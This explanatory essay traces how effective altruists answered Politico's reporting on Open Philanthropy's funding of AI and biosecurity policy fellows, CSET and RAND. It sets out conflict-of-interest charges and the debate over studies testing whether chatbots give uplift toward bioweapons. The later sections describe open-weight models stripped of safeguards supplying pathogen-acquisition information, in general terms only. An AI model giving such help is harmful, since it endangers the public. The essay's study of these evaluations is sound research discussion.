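# How effective altruists answered Politico's reporting on their influence in biosecurity and AI policy

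## What Politico reported and the three charges it contained

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and people who compared charities by how much good each dollar did, and much of its early money went to global health. Many of its members now give priority to preventing global catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. The movement's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff study causes and recommend grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of those grants.

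In the last three months of 2023, Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, published a series of articles on how this money was being spent in Washington. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for research on catastrophic risks from AI and biology, and for fellows who advised Congress and federal agencies on those risks. Critics quoted in the series called the result fearmongering. Two of the articles, dated 13 October and 30 December, contain most of what people have argued about since.

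### The fellowship, the think tanks and the sums

The Horizon fellowship places technology and biosecurity specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays them. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, had noticed while recruiting for a think tank that people with technical knowledge had few ways into policy work. He ran the first round of the fellowship at Open Philanthropy, then moved it to a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Zwetsloot described how it works in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training and then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds one or two years of full-time work. Most fellows at that time had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates $70,000. Binghamton University's *Apply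 for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) is a call for applications to the 2027 cohort, which will join more than 100 other fellows and alumni.

Open Philanthropy put the cost of the first cohort, in 2022, at $2,869,940, including grants to some of the host organisations. Later accounts give this figure as "about $3 million". Ten of the 15 fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity, according to the biographies Open Philanthropy published. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. One of the two in Congress was Max Katz, a physicist from the chipmaker Nvidia, who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office and supported the Senate AI Caucus.

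The larger sums went to two think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies new technologies and national security at Georgetown University, in January 2019. The grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, gives the funder's reasons and doubts. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that security officials tended to confuse technological superiority with safety, and they wanted policymakers to take the danger of AI accidents seriously. But they also called the benefits and risks of advanced AI "currently speculative and poorly understood", and worried that the new centre might bring on regulation too early. CSET later announced a further $42 million from Open Philanthropy, which took its total funding for 2019 to 2025 past $100 million.

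RAND, a much older and larger nonprofit, has done research for the US government since the 1940s. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House and became RAND's president in 2022. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, which he put into a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy then made a biosecurity gift on the same terms. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on 2023 tax records, lists that gift as $10 million. Open Philanthropy later listed a RAND biosecurity gift of $14 million, possibly because it had added to the original sum.

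Those two gifts account for Politico's figure of more than $15 million to RAND in 2023, but that figure was low. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a third gift of $10.5 million, awarded in October 2023, the month of Bordelon's first article. This brings the year's total to about $26 million. Good Ventures supplied $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants to RAND that Grantable found in tax filings for 2020 to 2024. Those filings leave out the federal contracts that provide most of RAND's income, so Open Philanthropy supplied most of RAND's philanthropic money but not most of its budget.

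AI policy and biosecurity share funders and fellows partly because the risks overlap. A chatbot that explains laboratory methods well might help a novice make a pathogen, and protein-design software might help an expert make a more dangerous one. Developers test for these risks. RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, by researchers from RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described assessments that OpenAI was running with Los Alamos National Laboratory and argued for much more of this testing. The overlap has grown since then. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described biosecurity as "increasingly focused on the role of AI", and Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* states that more than $260 million in grants aim to guard against catastrophic biological risks, "especially ones from advanced technology".

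### The articles of October and December 2023

Bordelon's article of 13 October, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", mainly reported that fellows paid with Open Philanthropy's money were working on AI or biosecurity in Congress and federal agencies. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to prepare AI legislation, and each of the three had such a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article for Fortune's readers in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, listed other fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on two congressional committees that were helping to write AI rules. The arrangement was legal, and Lazzaro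 traced it to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover such salaries.

Lazzaro also wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding this influence "covertly". That is wrong for at least the first cohort, because Open Philanthropy had published the fellows' names, their hosts and the cost on its website. Much of the October article can be checked in the same way, since its claims about who paid whom concern matters of record. Bordelon also interviewed critics and received written answers from Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson.

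The best-known critic in it was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He argued that talk of long-term danger drew attention away from the harm AI systems were already doing, and that nobody had shown the danger to be likely. "What is the basis for these claims?" he asked, in a passage reproduced by EA Forum users in the thread *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*. He summarized the message of Open Philanthropy's allies to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

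Before the second article, President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and in November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reporters pointed out that the board members from outside the company all had connections to EA. In early December Bordelon wrote about congressional fellows funded by companies such as Google and Microsoft, so effective altruists were not the only target. In the middle of the month Bordelon reported that RAND researchers had been important in shaping the executive order. Matheny had told RAND staff in October that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre for biological threats, gave a narrower account in VentureBeat's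 *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, saying that the centre had no direct part in the order and had not known of it, though its work might have influenced some provisions indirectly.

The article of 30 December, "When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington", was as much about effective altruists' culture as about who paid their salaries. Bordelon wrote that "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism had arrived in Washington and was "dominating" the handling of AI at the White House, in Congress and in think tanks. The article also extended the complaint to biosecurity, quoting an unnamed biosecurity researcher in Washington who called the EA-linked funders "an epic infiltration". VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated the phrase in January 2024.

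These claims are harder to test than the October ones. A researcher who depends on a large funder has good reason to stay anonymous, but anonymity prevents readers from knowing how many people share the view or what they saw. "Dominating" is also a judgement, and some officials rejected it. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department whose company takes no philanthropic money, told VentureBeat that people in government had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". He rejected the idea that anyone had duped them.

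### Three charges

Bordelon's critics were making at least three complaints, and a reply to one of them does little to answer the others.

The charge readers noticed first was conflict of interest, in which a person's duty to judge impartially competes with a stake, financial or otherwise, in the outcome. A fellow in a Senate office owes the senator independent advice while drawing a salary from an organisation with views on the bill. The Washington Examiner reported that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to this arrangement. The funder, Open Philanthropy, also had ties to companies that the bill would regulate. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. The charge is about a person's position, not the quality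 of their advice. A fellow paid this way who urged a senator to license large AI models would still have a conflict of interest even if laboratories with no connection to the funder had shown the danger to be real and scientists went on choosing their topics as they always did.

Alarm without evidence means telling policymakers that a danger is more likely or more severe than the available evidence supports. Venkatasubramanian's question about the basis for the claims falls under this charge. So does a remark by Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the AI company AI21 Labs, who told VentureBeat that the movement mixed thoughtful attention to responsible use with "less grounded fear-mongering". Shoham's company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Shoham has a stake too. The charge can be true even when nobody has a conflict of interest. For example, a professor with no shares in AI and no grant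 from anyone involved might read a study in which participants plan a biological attack with a chatbot, overlook that it had no control group working without one, and warn a committee that chatbots have made bioterrorism easy. The warning would go beyond the evidence, even though the professor gained nothing by it and no other scientist changed course.

Distortion of a research field is the charge that a funder's priorities have changed which questions researchers study, whom institutions hire or what people will say in public, and have moved the field away from what its own members would otherwise have judged most important. "An epic infiltration" is mainly a charge of this kind. It requires neither a private stake nor a false statement. A donor who owns nothing in AI and wants no law passed might pay generously for work on engineered pandemics, and every resulting paper might be sober and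 correct, but young scientists could still leave the study of ordinary outbreaks for the better-paid work. Distortion is harder to establish than a conflict of interest, which can be found in financial records, or an exaggerated risk, which can be tested by experiment, because it requires some idea of what the field would have done without the money.

Venkatasubramanian's sentence about being scared out of your mind shows how easy it is to conflate the charges. Its first half is about alarm and its second is about self-interest, and a listener who accepts one is likely to accept the other.

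### How much of a reply there was

Effective altruists replied less in public than the scale of the accusation might suggest. The *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* thread drew eight comments. Several complained that a few minutes of searching would have shown the reporter how much the movement had written about the likelihood of AI catastrophe. But the commenters did not all agree. One called the point about investments, board seats and marriage "a very reasonable thing to say", and another wrote that AI safety had plenty of arguments and very little evidence.

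Much of the argument took place elsewhere, in statements to reporters, in interviews such as Zwetsloot's and Nevo's, and in Forum and LessWrong posts that discussed the bioweapons studies or the funder's habits without mentioning Politico. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, posted clarifications about what the team funds in *lukeprog's quick takes*, to address misconceptions "in rationalist and effective altruist spaces".

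In May 2024 Bordelon judged that lobbyists opposed to strict AI safety rules had gained the upper hand in Washington. He described a loose campaign, led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, which presented AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. Jay Obernolte, who co-chaired the House task force on AI, called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path". His co-chair, Ted Lieu, had said a year earlier that he was "freaked out" by such models. Lieu now told Politico that fear of them was not enough to legislate on, and that someone would first have to name the harm a law was meant to prevent.

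## Conflict of interest: paying for both research and policy staff

People who accused Open Philanthropy of a conflict of interest meant different things. Some meant that the funder, or the people who run it, had a financial stake in legislation. Others meant that it had a policy agenda, which a funder can have without any prospect of profit, as an environmental charity does when it campaigns for cleaner rivers. Still others meant only that it appeared to have a financial stake or an agenda, an appearance that can damage trust in a senator's advisers even if their advice is sound.

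### The biosecurity fellow in Senator Young's office

The Horizon fellow in the office of Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, is a useful case for telling these apart, because the fellow worked on biosecurity and apparently had little to do with AI companies. Bordelon reported the placement in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). Young's spokesperson said the fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was focusing on Young's role as a member of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

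It was hard to establish who paid this fellow. Open Philanthropy's list of the first 15 fellows has no biosecurity fellow in Congress, so Young's fellow probably came with a later group. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first $3 million, saying the number was "in flux". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, so Moskovitz and Tuna very probably paid at least part of the salary. Open Philanthropy made its biosecurity gift to RAND in May of the same year.

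There is little evidence of a financial stake in this case. Bordelon named no biotechnology investment that Young's work could have made more valuable. Moskovitz did own part of Anthropic, and a rule requiring developers to test whether their chatbots could help users with pathogens would have affected the company. But the office said the fellow did little work on AI.

Open Philanthropy wanted the government to do more about catastrophic pandemics, and it was paying both for research on the subject and for a fellow who advised Senator Young on it. If a RAND report had recommended tighter control of DNA synthesis and the fellow had then recommended the report to Young, the senator would seem to have heard from two independent experts, when one donor was supporting both. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is the main reason to worry more about a funder that pays for both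 research and staff than about one that pays for either alone. The spokesperson's assurance about AI did not address it.

Bordelon found that a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had taken a plan for licensing advanced AI directly to congressional staff. In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND, Alstott emailed the detailed plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that Alstott asked recipients not to post the draft because it was not final, and that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. In September Alstott testified about existential risks from AI, particularly in biosecurity, to a Senate subcommittee. The timing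 doesn't show that the gift led to the plan, since Alstott had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and may already have held these views.

### The ethics argument and the replies to it

Bordelon's two ethics experts reasoned from similar premises. Fellows help write laws and explain technology to lawmakers, and their funder has an interest in what those laws contain. Paying someone's salary gives a funder some influence over the work, even without giving instructions, and Congress cannot take that influence into account if it doesn't know about it.

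But they drew different conclusions. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Stretton's rule would have taken Young's fellow off biosecurity whether or not anyone stood to profit, while the fellow could have stayed under Skaggs's rule if the funding was fully disclosed.

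Nobody disputed that fellows take part in legislation. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applicants listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's duties. Senate offices answered only that the senator makes the decisions, and Martin Heinrich's office added that senior aides supervise its fellow. Both points apply to all junior staff, including those who decide what the senator reads.

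The premise about the funder's interests drew the most replies. Besides the grant to OpenAI and Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Bordelon listed several other ties:

- Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and Asana and OpenAI shared a board member.
- Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board.
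- Karnofsky had once been the roommate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.
- Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had joined the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Hiday called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

Levine replied that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or their grantees. This may well be true, but good motives don't remove a conflict of interest. Karnofsky was more candid on the EA Forum, when a reader asked about a move into policy work. He said he had a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife, who did not plan to sell all her shares. "I have a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away," he wrote. He added that the policies he favoured would probably lower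 the value of those shares, if they affected it at all, but he didn't expect this to reassure everyone.

Moskovitz promised that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". That deals with personal enrichment, but the philanthropy would still gain when Anthropic does well, and could then pay for more fellows and research.

Levine also argued that strict rules for the most powerful models would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic by imposing costs that start-ups and independent researchers would escape, because they "are building less dangerous systems". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, instead expected a licensing system to entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Each could be right about different firms, since a rule that burdens only frontier developers helps start-ups that never train a frontier model but creates a barrier for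 those that hope to. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, whereas Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This disagreement makes it hard to believe that the fellows were simply carrying out the wishes of the AI companies close to their funder.

Levine and Zwetsloot both addressed whether the salary brought influence by stressing how little control the funder had. Levine said Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Zwetsloot said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices.

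Open Philanthropy's own documents suggest that this separation was less complete. It issued the 2021 call in its own name, for people with an interest or expertise in "the long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and described managing those impacts as one of its top priorities. Applicants had to submit a statement of motivation. Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows directly, and renewing a fellowship required its agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's. The consultants may have done all the selecting, as Levine said, but applicants would have had good reason to think that Open Philanthropy was choosing. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also promised "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. By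 the time Bordelon wrote, the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

Inviting like-minded people to apply affects who applies, but it is not a test of belief. The first cohort gives Zwetsloot some support. One fellow had researched algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Another had been an organiser with Data for Black Lives. In September 2023, that group helped hold a briefing in Congress on the civil rights harms of existing AI, the subject Raji feared the fellows would crowd out.

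Skaggs suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide where the fellows came from, and compared this to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly independent foundation. Horizon published its fellows' biographies, so it was not hiding who they were. Skaggs had a better case about the money, since neither Levine nor Zwetsloot answered the reporter's questions about later funding.

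### Fellowships with other sponsors

Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), pay for technology fellows in Congress. Seven weeks after the first article, Bordelon (2023) looked at those programmes in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. AAAS had just placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, including Heinrich's and Rounds's. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the money. The idea had come from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive. AAAS said the companies had no say over who the fellows were or where they went, much as Horizon had said of its own funder. Horizon had given $150,000 to help start the AAAS programme.

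The AAAS cohort looks worse than Horizon's on financial conflicts of interest, because companies that sell AI were helping to pay people who advised on AI law, and none of those companies had promised to give the proceeds away. But the comparison excuses Horizon only if critics had singled it out, and Stretton made the same complaint about AAAS, asking readers to imagine large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

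TechCongress is the more awkward comparison for Horizon. Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, provided its first funding, but by 2023 it had taken no corporate money for two years and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, wanted generalists and called it "a red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. Horizon recruits specialists in AI and biosecurity, which are its main funder's priorities. TechCongress is therefore much less likely to break Stretton's rule.

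Fellowships drew criticism even when their corporate ties were disclosed. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows whose posts were openly named after Google and Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, thought this arrangement was almost certainly unethical, but he also considered outside fellowships a valuable stopgap while Congress was unwilling to pay for its own experts.

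Horizon's defenders relied heavily on that shortage. Zwetsloot told Politico that ideally government offices would have permanent experts and not need fellowships. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, noted that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs go into government. It also found that Horizon had placed all of its more than 50 fellows, and that all who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. These are good results for a recruitment programme, but they don't show whether the fellows' advice was independent, and a critic who fears lasting influence would find it more worrying than reassuring that the fellows stayed.

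### How effective altruists argued about it

Commenters in the October thread on the EA Forum were split between resenting the reporter and agreeing with part of the article. One accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage and of holding EA's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. The commenter who found the conflict-of-interest point "very reasonable" added that people who trusted Open Philanthropy less were not necessarily acting in bad faith. This commenter guessed, with about 70 per cent confidence, that Horizon would look no riskier than other foundations and companies that advise on legislation, and asked for evidence either way, but none of the replies provided any.

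A third participant thought complaining about journalists was beside the point. Effective altruists might have written thousands of posts on the dangers of AI, this person argued, but they had written them for one another, using jargon and assumptions that outsiders don't share. The participant wrote that Open Philanthropy did influence Congress, and that the community should treat the articles as a reason to take public advocacy seriously.

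Early in 2024 another member posted a list of Politico's articles about the movement, with some speculation about what the reporter might do next. A newcomer to AI policy found it funny that the press saw EA as a kind of Illuminati, but said that posting a list of critical articles without explanation gave exactly that impression. The member who posted the list replied that policymakers read Politico, that effective altruists should know how Washington saw them, and that the list might help someone write a response. This member did not think Bordelon was especially hostile, because they had found the articles on other technology lobbies just as critical.

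Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, gave a fuller defence of the funder in November 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent "almost no time directly advocating for specific policy ideas" and instead paid many people to develop and debate them. By his account, these grantees often argued for different and sometimes nearly opposite policies, and some didn't believe that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. He added that organisations Open Philanthropy had supported regularly proposed rules that almost every leading AI company opposed. If this is right, on many questions the funder had no single line for a fellow to follow. A funder can still shape a debate by choosing which participants to pay, and Muehlhauser himself wanted substantial regulation of frontier companies.

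Unlike Levine in his comments to Politico, he also conceded that some organisations might do better with funders who lacked Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' "past or present connections" to AI companies and to particular grantees. He said his staff regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists and had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from them in the past year.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that this gave a misleading picture of who decides. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and said that an applicant's chances therefore depended on what Moskovitz and Tuna would accept. Muehlhauser said that the figure was wrong, including for his own team. Habryka offered to bet on it, but acknowledged that the share might be much lower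 in AI governance and policy, the area most relevant to Horizon. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, but said that its grantees, including Horizon's fellows, often worked with Republicans.

In a 2025 podcast, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy could afterwards support only projects that were obviously safe for his reputation. Those dates fall on either side of Politico's articles, but his claim does not link the change to them. The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an interview but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka also had a stake in the matter, because Good Ventures had stopped supporting his organisation.

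Moskovitz had objected to a similar description in an earlier Forum discussion. He agreed that some grants had hurt the movement's reputation as well as his own, but wrote that "PR" was too narrow a word for what concerned him. Defending and overseeing contentious grants took energy and attention, and he wanted other donors to share that responsibility. In both accounts, most of the money depends on one couple's willingness to be associated with a project. Politico's complaint was different, because the critics in Bordelon's reporting feared that the donors were pushing an agenda too hard, while Habryka feared they had become too cautious to support one.

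### Later reporting and the Anthropic shares

By late 2025 attention had moved to export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner reported that one Horizon fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that another, at the agency that enforces them, had studied how they might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill giving American customers priority in buying top chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Horizon replied that it did "not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organisations directed the fellows' work. It had by then placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and someone who knew the fellows said several doubted the case for controls. The report established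 that fellows worked on subjects their funder cared about, but not that any of them had changed a bill.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to trace how Matheny, then in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had launched. Buchanan then helped design the chip controls, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that such appointments let AI companies shape policy "from the inside".

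Unlike at Horizon, however, the donor was not covering Buchanan's salary. Georgetown kept paying him, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Anthropic's letter dates from 2025, so it is poor evidence of why Buchanan had favoured the controls years earlier. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article includes no reply from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

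In September 2026 the attacks came from the administration itself. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and a Pentagon under-secretary who called its ideology "dangerous". In these remarks, the officials condemned a set of beliefs and alleged nothing that an ethics office could investigate.

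The financial ties have since changed. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky. At about the same time, Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic shares, which the Washington Examiner valued at roughly $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the New York Times reported that the couple had moved the shares, by then worth billions, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) excerpts the article on LessWrong. Moskovitz told the newspaper that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". An investor hoping for a higher share price would not normally say this. But Levine, speaking for the couple, declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether the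 proceeds will pay for more policy fellows, or whether the people who control the shares also recommend grants.

Anthropic's founders may soon matter more to this question than Moskovitz. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued their pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity at $112 billion. An earlier estimate of $37.8 billion, in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. The founders have not said that the money will go to AI policy, and Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Even so, one EA Forum commenter argued that merely expecting such gifts gives the whole movement a conflict of interest, because people who hope for Anthropic's money may criticise the company less or adjust their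 policy proposals to suit it.

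## Alarm without evidence: the argument over the bioweapons studies

The most detailed case that effective altruists were raising alarm without evidence appeared on LessWrong in autumn 2023. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed up every source that one policy paper cited on biological weapons, and concluded that the citations gave only "an illusion of evidence". The essay was not a reply to Politico, but it took up Suresh Venkatasubramanian's question about the basis for such claims.

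*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release with open weights, at least at first. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The risk of biological weapons was one of the paper's main reasons for concern.

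### Two tests for a dangerous chatbot

1a3orn proposed two tests that any such argument should pass. One, the substitution test, is whether a model gives people information that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain gunpowder protects nobody, because an encyclopedia explains it too. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the internet and other existing sources alone. To measure it, they need a control group that works without the model.

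The blocker test is whether a lack of information is what stops an attacker. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. 1a3orn argued that if knowledge were only 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a chatbot could remove at most that 0.1 per cent.

This arithmetic adds up the difficulties, but an attacker has to get through every step, so the chances multiply. Doubling the chance of getting past the knowledge step doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however hard the laboratory work is. The blocker test still matters, because if the chance of success is minute, doubling it leaves it minute.

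Chris Leong, commenting on the EA Forum, raised a different objection, this one to the substitution test. He argued that small inconveniences put people off, so a chatbot could make things worse even if it only repeated what a patient person could find in a library. This is plausible, but it is also a claim about uplift, and one would test it with a control group.

### Where the citations led

Some of the citations were background, including two chemistry papers that described connecting GPT-4 to laboratory software. In one, human experts had built 17 tools for the model to use. 1a3orn thought anyone able to set up such a system probably didn't need the model.

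The policy paper also cited AI companies. It relied on OpenAI's safety report for the claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful compounds, but OpenAI had written that these compounds were publicly available online. Anthropic's evidence was better. Its staff had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours and judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than internet access alone. They thought the effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that it would become a real danger within two to three years. Dario Amodei told Congress much the same. But Anthropic released no data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts had spent comparable time looking for the same information online. 1a3orn called Anthropic's account "more than zero evidence", but not a sound basis for policy.

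That left two papers that 1a3orn considered attempts at science. One was an overview of how people might misuse chatbots and biological design software. It speculated that chatbots might have helped some failed weapons programmes, but called it an open question how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching such subjects. 1a3orn thought this reasonable, but objected to the policy paper citing the overview in support of a claim it had left open.

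The other was an experiment by researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and elsewhere. They asked three groups of students with no graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested candidate pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. No group tried the same task with a search engine, and their paper did not discuss how much of the information was easy to find online. 1a3orn found much of it in a handful of searches. The Center for AI Safety had cited the same experiment in its own report, so readers of several policy papers could easily have mistaken one piece of evidence for several.

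SecureBio's researchers released a second study while 1a3orn was writing. Participants with some training in biology questioned two versions of an open-weight model, one with its safeguards and one without. The version with safeguards mostly refused to help. The version without them gave some participants nearly all the key information for obtaining a dangerous virus, but the study again had no control group, and the researchers themselves had found all of that information in published sources. When participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the model themselves to see whether it could have produced the missing answer. They reported that it could guide a user quickly if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. A critic on the EA Forum objected that a novice can't do this.

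The researchers had also given the unsafeguarded model extra training on published virology papers. Critics asked why anyone should blame the model, rather than the papers, for the information it could then provide. In a revised version, the researchers wrote that the extra training had made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn objected that they had added this claim after the criticism and reported no experiment to support it.

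1a3orn then traced the funding. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, $77,000 to the overview's author, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had published the policy paper. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Perhaps Open Philanthropy had sincerely wanted to know whether open-weight models were dangerous but had failed to notice that the experiments could not show this, and policy writers had then overstated the results. Or perhaps it had already wanted a ban and had paid for "science" good enough to cite in a footnote supporting one.

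The map shows who received money, but not what anyone asked for in return. It fits both explanations equally well, and 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie between them. The complaint about method is stronger and doesn't depend on motive. Apart from Anthropic's unpublished work, 1a3orn found no study in the chain that might have concluded that the biological risk from open-weight AI was acceptable.

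### What the researchers conceded

The fullest concession came from a_g, a co-author of the second SecureBio study. According to a_g, a comparison with internet search would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and the team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it. Without that comparison, the claim that current open-weight models significantly increased the risk from non-experts did not follow from the paper. The team might have made its case without running the experiment, a_g added, but policymakers would have found the point less clear.

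This last admission partly supports 1a3orn. When researchers run an experiment to make an existing belief vivid to policymakers, they are giving a demonstration. Demonstrations can be useful, but readers tend to mistake them for tests.

a_g did not give up the claim about future models. On this view 1a3orn had mistaken what chatbots were for. A textbook contains information, whereas a good chatbot can act as a cheap tutor, answering the questions that a beginner would otherwise take to a senior graduate student. Anyone certain that such a tutor would never help with weapons should also be willing to bet that it would have almost no effect on drug development or biology in the next three to ten years.

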